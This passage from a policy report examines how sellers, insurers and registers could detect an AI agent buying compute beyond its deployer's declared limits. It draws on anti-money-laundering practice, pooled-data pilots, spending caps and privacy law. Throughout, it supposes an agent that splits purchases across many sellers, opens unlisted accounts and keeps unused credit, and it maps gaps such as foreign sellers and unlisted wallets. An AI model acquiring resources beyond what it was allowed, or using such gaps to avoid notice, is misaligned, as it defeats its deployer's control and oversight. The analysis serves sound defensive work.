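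Combining the agents can also hide one agent's high spending. If 14 of the company's agents spend $350 each and the last spends $600, the total is $5,500, which is below $6,000. Counting each agent separately would reveal the $600, but it would also give every new copy of an agent its own allowance, so an outsider would probably need both the total and the individual figures.

### How banks treat split payments

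For decades, financial regulators have dealt with structuring, the splitting of a large transaction to stay below a reporting threshold. US law makes structuring a crime even if the money was earned honestly. There is no equivalent offence for spreading purchases of computing power across companies.

Banks also have to add up linked transactions. If a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, and the bank knows both deposits are hers, it must report them as a single deposit of $11,000. Some thresholds in EU rules also apply to the total of several payments that appear to be linked.

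A bank sometimes has to treat related companies as one customer. Under FinCEN's guidance, banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, but should combine their cash transactions if the businesses aren't run separately, for example because they share staff and premises and pay each other's bills. The export rule on remote access to chips counts connected data centres together for much the same reason. A compute seller could likewise treat five accounts that share a card and an address as one customer.

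But a bank can only add up the deposits it knows about. If the restaurant owner deposits $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another, neither has to file a cash report. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 US law, partly addresses this. It lets financial institutions that have registered with FinCEN voluntarily share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from being sued for it. Cloud providers and compute marketplaces generally can't take part because they aren't financial institutions.

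Even if they could, someone would have to ask first, and none of the 20 sellers in the example has any reason to ask another about the shop.

### Sharing suspicions or sharing everything

Singapore has built a platform called COSMIC for banks to exchange information about suspicious customers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), says that COSMIC opened in April 2024 with six large banks. The platform covers the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information only if a customer's warning signs meet set thresholds.

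Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes how Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), planned for the platform to work. A bank could ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information to another bank, or put the customer on a watchlist that every member checks. In each case, it would have to explain its concerns. The platform would automatically alert MAS to large suspicious networks that span several banks.

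In COSMIC's first year, banks closed more than 1,150 suspicious accounts because they shared information, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. The count doesn't show how many account holders had done anything wrong. MAS plans to add more banks and types of crime to COSMIC within two years. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS wants to avoid "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers merely because they look risky.

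Sharing on COSMIC starts when a bank suspects a customer, so a similar platform for compute sellers would probably miss the shop. Its $300 purchases would not meet any sensible threshold for sharing, so the sellers would never find out about one another.

Five Dutch banks tried to solve this by monitoring their customers' payments jointly through a company called Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that TMNL was a private initiative with support from the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the central bank and two ministries.

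TMNL's legal basis was weak from the start. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that Dutch law did not allow banks to monitor transactions jointly. A planned law would have let them outsource the work to a joint facility, though only to generate alerts. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation then set narrower limits, allowing banks to exchange data only about higher-risk customers or customers whose risk they need more information to judge. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation.

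The Dutch parliament and the data protection authority had also objected on privacy grounds. NL Times reports that Finance Minister Heinen wants to reopen the discussion.

TMNL's approach is much closer than COSMIC's to what the splitting example requires. The shop isn't a higher-risk customer at any of the 20 sellers, and its purchases look suspicious only when added together. To find it, the sellers would have to pool records about customers they have no reason to suspect. The EU has declined to give banks general permission to do that, even though banks are legally required to look for serious crimes.

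### What pooled data add

Project Aurora tested how much pooling could help. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, ran the first phase, which ended in 2023. The researchers used simulated payments because no bank could hand over real ones. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts.

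The simulation included structuring, which bankers also call smurfing. A launderer deposits cash in amounts below the reporting threshold, then moves the money through one or more layers of accounts to its destination. In the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, researchers gave their detectors clues such as how many different accounts each customer dealt with, how quickly money moved on, and how close the amounts were to reporting thresholds. Payments that bunch just below a threshold are suspicious because the size of ordinary bills doesn't depend on the threshold.

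The researchers compared fixed rules with several kinds of machine learning. A graph neural network, which examines the pattern of links between accounts as well as each account's own payments, performed best. They also varied how much data the detectors could use, then repeated the tests with tools meant to protect privacy. The table gives results for the best machine-learning method in each pooled arrangement. Reductions in false positives are relative to rules applied by each bank alone.

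| What the detector could use | Launderers found | Fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Pooled data from all six countries | About 80% | More than 75% |
| The same, with privacy tools | About 75% | 80% |
| Pooled data within each country, with privacy tools | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
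| Banks train a shared model but keep their payment data | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The project's headline result is that machine learning on data pooled with privacy tools found three times as many launderers as simple rules at separate banks. Pooling accounts for only part of that gain, because machine learning at separate banks already found more than half the launderers. Pooling raised that share to 80%, an increase by a factor of at most about 1.6.

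To protect privacy, the researchers wanted to encrypt all the payment data in a way that still allows calculations, but the encrypted data were too large for their computers, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. They instead encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment details. When banks shared what their models had learned without sharing any payments, each bank got better at finding launderers among its own customers but could miss links to accounts at other banks. Those links are most of the evidence in the case of the shop's agent, because each purchase looks normal on its own.

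*Project Hertha*, a later project by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, found a smaller benefit. Researchers simulated a year of payments by 1.8 million accounts at eight banks in one country. The comparison was fairer because the banks used machine learning from the start. They identified 44% of the criminal accounts on their own and 49% with risk scores from a payment system that had data on transfers between banks. They flagged 1% of all accounts in both cases.

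The BIS Innovation Hub calls this improvement material but small. Pooling helped more against unfamiliar schemes, where it raised the number of accounts found by 26%, and it worked best against schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. The shop's 20 sellers are more like those schemes than like the average case.

But Hertha's detectors were trained on examples of past crimes. Detectors without such examples found only 6% of the criminal accounts, and 92–95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Trained detectors using the same payment-system data found 39%. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of agents acquiring resources, so detectors using pooled compute records might perform more like the untrained ones. Hertha also included no business accounts, so its results may not apply to a shop.

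Both simulations probably make pooling look easier than it would be for compute sellers. Aurora assumed that every institution used the same data format and left no fields blank. A cloud provider, a GPU marketplace and a model seller may not even sell in the same units. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page, updated in July 2025, says that real-world tests are essential to find out whether these arrangements are practical.

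### Linking accounts at one seller

Companies already link accounts that falsely appear to belong to different customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. A busy customer could easily send that many, so volume alone would not have singled out a typical account.

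Anthropic connected the DeepSeek accounts through their shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It traced the Moonshot accounts through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

Much of the traffic came through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning an account achieved little, because the network replaced it.

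These figures are Anthropic's own, and the accused companies compete with it. Anthropic reports no error rate for its links, and nobody can count the accounts it missed. Unlike the shop's sellers, Anthropic also saw much of the activity on its own service and could compare the wording of the requests. An agent that leaves prepaid credit unused at 20 companies produces no requests to compare.

In 2023, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a group called PurpleUrchin that had opened more than 130,000 accounts on several cloud services and used free trials and unpaid capacity to mine cryptocurrency. No payment record would have shown the total, because the group avoided paying for much of what it used.

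Matching accounts by their similarities becomes riskier as the number of accounts grows. A million accounts form about 500 billion possible pairs, so a matching rule that links only one unrelated pair in a billion still creates about 500 false links. For example, two shops that use the same bookkeeper might share an address, a card and a computer. A seller that combined their purchases would see one customer whose spending had doubled.

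### Could one identifier follow the agent?

Sellers would make fewer matching errors if each agent used a single identifier for all its purchases. Companies in financial markets already have one, a 20-character code called the Legal Entity Identifier. An agent's identifier could have one part for the deployer and another for the agent, so that a seller could count purchases by either. The issuer would have to check the deployer first, and sellers would have to require the identifier at sign-up.

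An identifier would make it possible to add up the purchases, but one of the companies, or a body they all trusted, would still have to do it. If the identifier was voluntary, its absence would be weak evidence, because many agents don't identify themselves. The shop's agent could keep filling in sign-up forms under the owner's name.

### Making resellers look through to the buyer

A look-through duty requires a reseller to find out who its customer is buying for and to keep a record that the original provider or an authority can request. The export rule on rented chips already applies this idea to companies with Chinese parents. To check for agents, a provider could ask its resellers whether any buyer had accounts with several of them.

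Every company in the chain has to pass on the correct customer's name. If there are three links between the provider and the shop, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the provider gets the right name about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The duty also helps only with purchases that lead back to the same provider, so it doesn't help if the agent's 20 sellers each own their machines.

### Adding up without showing the records

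Some cryptographic methods would let companies calculate a customer's total without showing one another their bills. Suppose three sellers billed the shop $300, $250 and $350. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other sellers. Each then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to $900, but no seller has learned what either of the others billed.

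The sellers would first have to establish that they had the same customer. They could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Project Aurora did not test this method, although its report recommends looking into it. Monthly totals contain much less data than full payment records, so using them might avoid the computing problems that Aurora ran into. In Singapore, five banks have combined past transactions in a pilot that replaces account details with hashes, according to GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore’s Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses*.

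Matching works only if the companies hold the same details about a customer. If one seller has the owner's name and another has only a wallet address, they can't discover that they serve the same shop, however good the cryptography is. Companies would also need permission to run the calculation on all their customers, which is where TMNL failed.

A card network could already do some of this. If the shop's four cards were all on one network, that network would handle 16 of the 20 payments. But it deals with card numbers rather than shops, so the four banks would have to tell it that the cards had the same owner.

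### A central register

EU countries keep registers of who holds which bank account, so authorities can find a person's accounts without asking every bank. A register of compute accounts could work similarly if each seller reported every new account and the verified name of its holder. In the shop's case, the register would be useful even without spending data, because anybody with access could see 20 accounts where the owner had declared one.

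Many honest companies have several suppliers, so the count would mean little unless it were compared with a declaration. Somebody would also have to decide who may search the register and on what grounds, because it would show a good deal about how businesses operate.

Existing proposals mostly track chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide register of computing hardware, ownership records for each advanced chip, identity checks on buyers, and the power for governments to halt large training runs. Such a register could show where a data centre's GPUs came from, but it would not list a shop that rented one of them for 30 hours.

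### What remains out of reach

No rule about sellers' records covers what an agent runs on a machine its deployer already owns. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists this gap as a limitation of cloud billing records, and another is that nobody adds them up across providers. Ansari also notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among others, possibly in different countries, and that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when training is split this way.

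Further gaps come from foreign sellers and from cash-like tokens, which a holder can spend without giving a name. The table shows how they affect each remedy.

| Remedy | Deployer's own hardware | Sellers abroad | Cash-like tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | No seller is there to ask for it | Works if they choose to ask for it | A wallet can pay without one |
| Look-through duty | Covers the sale of the machine, not its use | Stops at the first reseller that the law can't reach | The reseller may have only an address to pass on |
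| Private matching | No bill to add | Missing from the total unless they join | Payments match only if they come from the same wallet |
| Central register | Could list purchases of large machines | Missing unless countries connect their registers | Lists the account at the seller, not the wallet's owner |

How much a gap in reporting matters depends on how the agent chose its suppliers. Suppose 16 of the 20 sellers report to a register that also records spending, and the other four are abroad and don't report. The register would show $4,800, which is still 12 times the declared limit, so an agent that had chosen sellers for their low prices would stand out. But if the agent or its deployer preferred sellers that didn't report, the register might contain only the shop's original cloud account, and the shop would appear to match its owner's description.

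## How could the records be used to check a deployer, and what would that cost?

A complete register of the shop's accounts would help little until somebody decided when to search it and what to do about an unexplained account. Sellers could monitor all their customers and report unusual ones. An authority could request one deployer's records after a complaint, or the shop owner could volunteer the records to support a claim that the agent is restrained.

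### Three uses of the same records

Sellers could watch every customer and compare each one's usage with what it said it would do, as Egan and Heim proposed for the very largest customers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Watching every customer could find an agent before anybody has complained, but it also produces the false alerts that make screening so expensive, and sellers would have to know every customer's stated task.

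An authority that waits for a complaint needs much less from the sellers, who keep their records and hand over what the law requires. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators summary usage figures on request and keeping the details confidential unless they are needed for an enforcement case.

Checking only agents that people have complained about also raises the base rate, the share of checked agents that are acquiring resources. Suppose people complain about 200 agents out of a million, and 20 of the 200 are acquiring resources. A detector that catches 90% of acquiring agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 18 acquiring agents and about two others, so roughly 90% of its alerts would be correct. When the same detector screened all million agents, 100 of which were acquiring, only 0.9% of its alerts were correct. But it would now miss at least 82 of the 100, mostly because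 nobody had complained about them. It would probably miss the shop's $90 purchase of computing credit for the same reason.

In the third case, the deployer starts the process. Heim and colleagues describe a customer showing its cloud provider that it trained several small models rather than one large one, which might have come under stricter rules. The provider then checks the claim against actual usage. The shop would claim only that its agent stayed within $400 a month and one cloud account.

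| Use | What starts it | Whose records somebody examines | Which agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers watch and report | An odd purchase | Every customer's | Those that stay below each seller's threshold |
| An authority asks | A complaint | One deployer's | Those that nobody complains about |
| The deployer volunteers | The deployer wants others to believe it | Its own | Those whose deployers don't volunteer, or whose accounts aren't all on the list |

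### How the shop could support its claim

Suppose an insurer offers the shop cheaper cover against its agent's mistakes if the owner can show that the agent keeps to its limits. The insurer won't rely on the shop's own logs, because the owner or the agent could have edited them. Auditors often write directly to a company's bank to confirm its balances for a similar reason. A check for March might go like this:

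1. In February, the owner sends the insurer the declared limits: $400 a month, one cloud account, two small machines, and no credit left over at the end of the month. The insurer records the date, so the owner can't raise the limits later to fit the bills.
2. The owner lists every account the agent can use. These are the business card and the accounts with the cloud provider, the seller of model access and the help-desk company.
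3. In April, each company sends its statement straight to the insurer. Alternatively, it gives the owner a digitally signed copy to pass on. The bank's statement lists payees and amounts. The cloud provider's lists machines, reservations, projects, credentials and unused credit.
4. The insurer compares the statements with the limits and with one another. The cloud provider reports two machines, as declared, and the card total of $380 is below $400. But the bank's statement includes $90 for a compute marketplace that isn't on the owner's list.
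5. The insurer asks the owner, not the agent, about the $90. The owner discovers the extra account and gets a statement from the marketplace, which shows that the whole $90 is still unspent.

The owner can then ask for a refund, or keep the credit and declare a second account for April. If the insurer had made the same check in December, it would have asked about the $590 total and found the answer in the help-desk company's message count.

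The insurer found the marketplace account in March because the bank's statement included a company missing from the owner's list. No single spending limit had exposed the account, and the cloud provider's statement would have shown nothing wrong on its own.

The insurer doesn't need customer emails for any of this. If it also wanted to know what the two machines had been running, special hardware might eventually help. Heim and colleagues describe chips with a protected area that could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing its code or data, but they warned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

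A provider's statement is useful only if the provider has no reason to distort it. The shop's bank has little stake in how the agent looks. But Google builds its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues note the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such arrangements, and suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A small shop could therefore get more independent statements than some of the companies with the most capable agents.

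### The account that isn't on the list

The check worked because the agent paid with a listed card. If it had used a stablecoin wallet that the owner didn't know about, all four statements would have been accurate but shown nothing suspicious. Statements from listed accounts don't show that there are no others. Even an honest owner may be unable to list every account, because the agent may have opened one without telling anybody.

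A clean set of statements is stronger evidence when it covers more. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of acquiring agents would leave a trace in the listed accounts and 5% of bounded agents would leave something that looks like one. A clean set then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74 (70% divided by 95%), which lowers the probability that an agent is acquiring from one in 10,000 to only about one in 13,600. If the statements covered nearly everything, so that 90% of acquiring agents would leave a trace, a clean set would lower it to about one in 95,000.

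The insurer can make the list more complete in several ways. It can compare the shop's sales with the deposits in the listed bank account. If $500 a month is missing from the deposits, that money must have gone somewhere else. This comparison can find money diverted from the shop, but not money the agent earned from other sources. The insurer can also ask each company to search its records for other accounts with the same name, card or address. Finally, it can make the owner promise in the contract that the list is complete, which discourages deliberate omissions but not accidental ones.

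Heim and colleagues have a better answer for very large training runs. If the government sets a reporting threshold slightly above the computing power used to train today's models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies can supply that much, so somebody would probably notice. But this only works for enormous jobs, and the shop's agent can rent a small machine almost anywhere.

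### Stopping a purchase instead of finding it later

A hard cap is a limit that makes a purchase fail. The bank declines any payment that would take the card above $400 for the month, the cloud provider refuses to start a third machine, and the model seller rejects requests once the agent's key has used up its budget. Some products called budgets only send a warning, so the owner has to check which kind they have. The agent's credentials also must not let it raise the cap, for example by requesting a quota of ten machines instead of two.

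A clean statement for March shows that the agent didn't spend more than $400 on the card. A cap shows that it couldn't have, whatever its goals were and however well it understood the insurer's alarms. It also covers April before April has happened. If every account has a cap, and none of the accounts pays for another, then

most the agent can spend = sum of the caps

An agent with a card capped at $400 and a wallet that holds $200 and can't be topped up can spend at most $600 through them. An unlisted third account would make this total too low, just as it would leave the statements incomplete, so caps don't solve the problem of missing accounts. But an agent whose only money comes from the capped card has fewer ways to fund a third account.

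A spending cap weakens one kind of evidence. If an agent with an unlimited card spends $350 month after month, we can infer a little about its goals from its restraint. We can infer less from the same bills if the card stops at $400, because an agent that wanted to spend $4,000 might have produced them too. Refused transactions partly make up for this. If an agent tries to rent ten machines and is declined, the attempt is in the provider's log and is a good reason to question the owner, and nobody has lost money.

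Spending caps also cause problems when the deployer misjudges how much the agent will need. December's bills came to $590, or about $19 a day, so a $400 cap would have stopped the agent around 21 December, with the Christmas mail still coming in. A $665 cap, the more generous allowance suggested by earlier forecasting research, would have covered the month, but it would also have let the agent buy $285 of spare credit in March. Limits on what the agent may buy, such as the payee list in a payment mandate, don't have this particular trade-off.

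#### Limits in a file that software can read

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that accompanies an AI agent and states what the agent may do. Each rule specifies an action, its conditions and one of three results: allow, deny, or pass the decision to a person. The file can also contain exceptions, each with a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

In one example, an agent that makes payments at a bank may pay without asking if, among other conditions, the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000, and the agent has paid the recipient before. A person reviews any first payment of 1,000 or more to a recipient, and any payment with a higher risk score. The software also flags more than three payments in an hour, and the bank keeps the logs for 90 days.

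None of the three rules that Mavračić prints covers the $90 purchase, an ordinary small payment to a new company. The "allow" rule doesn't apply because the marketplace is new. The rule about new payees doesn't send the payment to a person because the amount is below 1,000, and nothing about the payment triggers a denial. The outcome would therefore depend on what the bank's software does by default. Complete limits are hard to write, even for someone designing the format.

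The shop owner could write a shorter file that allows payments to three companies up to $400 a month and sends everything else to the owner. This file would help the insurer mainly in step 1. Mavračić proposes recording each version with a hash before the agent starts work, so an insurer with a copy of the hash could check whether the owner had changed the rules since.

But the agent or the deployer's own software enforces the policy card. The bank example sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that break the policy, which would be unnecessary if an outside company enforced a hard cap. Mavračić suggests that agents could later produce cryptographic proofs that they had obeyed a rule without revealing the underlying data, but leaves this to future work. For now, outsiders can read in a policy card exactly what the deployer promised, but they can't count on the limits unless the bank or the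 cloud provider applies them too.

### What to do about an alert

Heim and colleagues list several mild measures a cloud provider could take before cutting a customer off. The provider could slow the customer's access, switch off one job, or reduce the customer's capacity while somebody investigates. They also want customers to have a way to appeal.

| Response | What happens to the shop | Harm if the alert is wrong |
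|---|---|---|
| Question | The owner gets a message asking about the purchase | A few minutes; owners who get many messages may stop reading them |
| Cap | Purchases above a set amount fail | The agent may stop during a busy month |
| Hold | Nobody can use the new credit or machine until the owner replies | Work that needs it has to wait |
| Report | An authority receives a file about the shop | The owner may never see the file or be able to correct it |
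| Closure | The shop loses the account | The mail goes unanswered; the shop may lose data and have trouble finding another seller |

The detector that screened a million agents raised 9,999 false alerts and 90 true ones. If each alert led to a question that took the owner five minutes to answer, innocent owners would spend about 830 hours in total, or about nine hours per acquiring agent found. If each alert instead led to a closure that cost an innocent shop $2,000 in business, losses would total about $20 million, or about $222,000 per acquiring agent found.

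Credit left over after the task is stronger evidence of acquisition than a high bill, and freezing it also does less damage. If the marketplace freezes the agent's unused $90, the support mail continues as before because it doesn't depend on that money. Freezing the account that pays for the language model would stop the agent's work within minutes.

A sensible company would probably start by asking the owner about the purchase, and go further only if the owner didn't answer or couldn't explain it. The company shouldn't send the question to the shop's email, because the agent reads and answers those messages.

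### Financial privacy

A full set of purchase records would show who supplies the shop, when it is busy, which AI models it prefers and perhaps that it is running out of money. Owners have good reasons to keep this from competitors and the government.

In the United States, constitutional protection for such records is weak. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people generally lose the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches for records they have shared with a company. One of the founding cases was about bank records. Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had asked Google which phones were near a robbery, and the Supreme Court held that obtaining the location data was a search.

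Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, welcome the decision and draw two questions from it. Are the data highly sensitive, and did the customer share them because they wanted the company to see or use them? The shop wants its bank to see its payments, since the bank has to make them, so payment records may well stay unprotected. The same goes for the number of machines on a cloud bill. The emails stored on those machines have a much stronger claim to protection, because the owner wanted the provider to store them, not read them. Courts may disagree, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* argues that businesses now have stronger grounds to contest broad demands for digital records.

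EU law requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a seller that collected an address for billing can't reuse it to look for suspicious agents without a separate legal basis. Heim and colleagues point out that the rules protect people more than companies, which makes their scheme for large AI developers easier to defend. That defense is weaker for a shop with a single owner, because data about the shop is much closer to data about a person. Sending the records to the US would be even harder, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring data there. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country instead.

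Egan and Heim expect the industry to resist any rule that seriously reduces privacy, citing the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple, but they say a provider can check its customers without access to their code or data. The records the insurer would use don't require that access either, but governments might still find other uses for them once somebody has gathered them. In 2022, according to Heim and colleagues, the US government used a foreign surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

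Voluntary statements avoid much of this, because the owner chooses what to show and to whom. But if most shops accept the insurer's offer, the rest may come under pressure to share, because a shop that keeps its bank records private will start to look as if it has something to hide.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Banks can already close accounts on vague suspicions, a practice known as debanking, and the dispute over it shows what might happen to the owners of AI agents. In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, reported on nine of the largest. It found that between 2020 and September 2025 their "reputation risk" policies had disadvantaged some customers because of their views or lawful business.

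CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan Chase, closed the accounts of merchants selling Trump-related goods. Some banks also turned away Democratic-leaning organisations. The OCC's preliminary findings (2025) describe a bank that would deal with gun makers and sellers only if they followed what the bank considered best practice. A cloud provider with a vague duty to stop "suspicious agents" could similarly impose its own ideas of how an agent should behave.

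The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and hundreds of individual decisions. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, it thought the policies might have affected smaller businesses more, while banks made exceptions for lucrative customers. Some banks gave customers reputation scores to make their judgements more rigorous, but the OCC couldn't establish that the scores measured the risk effectively. A company that gave the shop's agent a "resource acquisition score" might also be unable to show that the score measured the risk.

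Not everyone accepts the OCC's account. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) reports that experts see political motives behind the report and consider reputation risk very real. President Trump, who says banks rejected his own business, had ordered the review. Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator* adds that consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem. JPMorgan says the report covers a limited number of past cases, but also blames years of second-guessing by regulators for a "culture of caution" among banks. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026) notes that the report doesn't claim the banks necessarily broke the law.

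JPMorgan's complaint is relevant whoever is right about the politics, because a marketplace that regulators can punish for keeping a bad agent but not for dropping a good one will drop good ones, especially when each customer brings in only $90. Since June 2026, a rule has barred the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, from criticising banks over reputation risk. In Mondaq's *FDIC, OCC Adopt Debanking Final Rule*, FDIC chairman Travis Hill argues that such criticism can pressure banks into dropping law-abiding customers. Banks still decide for themselves whom to serve, according to Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk*.

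The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, accepts that banks don't have to take every customer, but wants them to use objective criteria based on risk. Whether an agent opened an account outside its declared limits is a much more objective test than whether a customer might embarrass the company. The test still doesn't settle when a company should close an account. An owner who declares low limits in good faith would fail it more often than one who declares absurdly high limits.

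### Who profits, who pays and who leaves

Sellers of computing power earn more when agents buy more. The marketplace made a sale when the shop's agent bought credit it didn't need, and would have to spend money to find out that it should have refused. Heim and colleagues worry mainly about providers with financial ties to AI developers, and propose licences and spot checks for providers. Those measures could also work for an ordinary marketplace, though a regulator would need a lot of staff to inspect thousands of small sellers. The voluntary check depends less on the marketplace's goodwill, because the bank's statement shows the purchase even if the marketplace doesn't report it.

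Checking costs small deployers the most relative to their budgets. If the shop paid $10 for each of the five statements in March, it would spend $50, an eighth of the agent's monthly budget. A company that runs 10,000 agents through the same five accounts might pay the same $50. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that customer checks could keep some people and businesses from using AI. Heim and colleagues fear that the burden could strengthen the largest cloud companies. They propose exempting small customers, but that would also leave the shop's agent unchecked.

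Deployers who dislike the checks can switch to other providers, as cloud companies warned when they opposed the 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers. Heim and colleagues compare this risk with the way Ireland attracted multinational companies through low taxes, and expect malicious customers in particular to move to countries with less scrutiny. The United States and its allies could respond by selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks, although Heim and colleagues warn that this could damage the American chip industry. The shop's agent, however, could run on small machines that don't need such chips.

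The insurer's discount for signed statements gives honest deployers a reason to stay with sellers that issue them. A deployer with something to hide can give up the discount and use a seller that doesn't. That would at least leave the insurer with fewer deployers to be unsure about, though they would also include some who value their privacy, some who hadn't done the paperwork, and some whose preferred cloud provider doesn't issue the statements.
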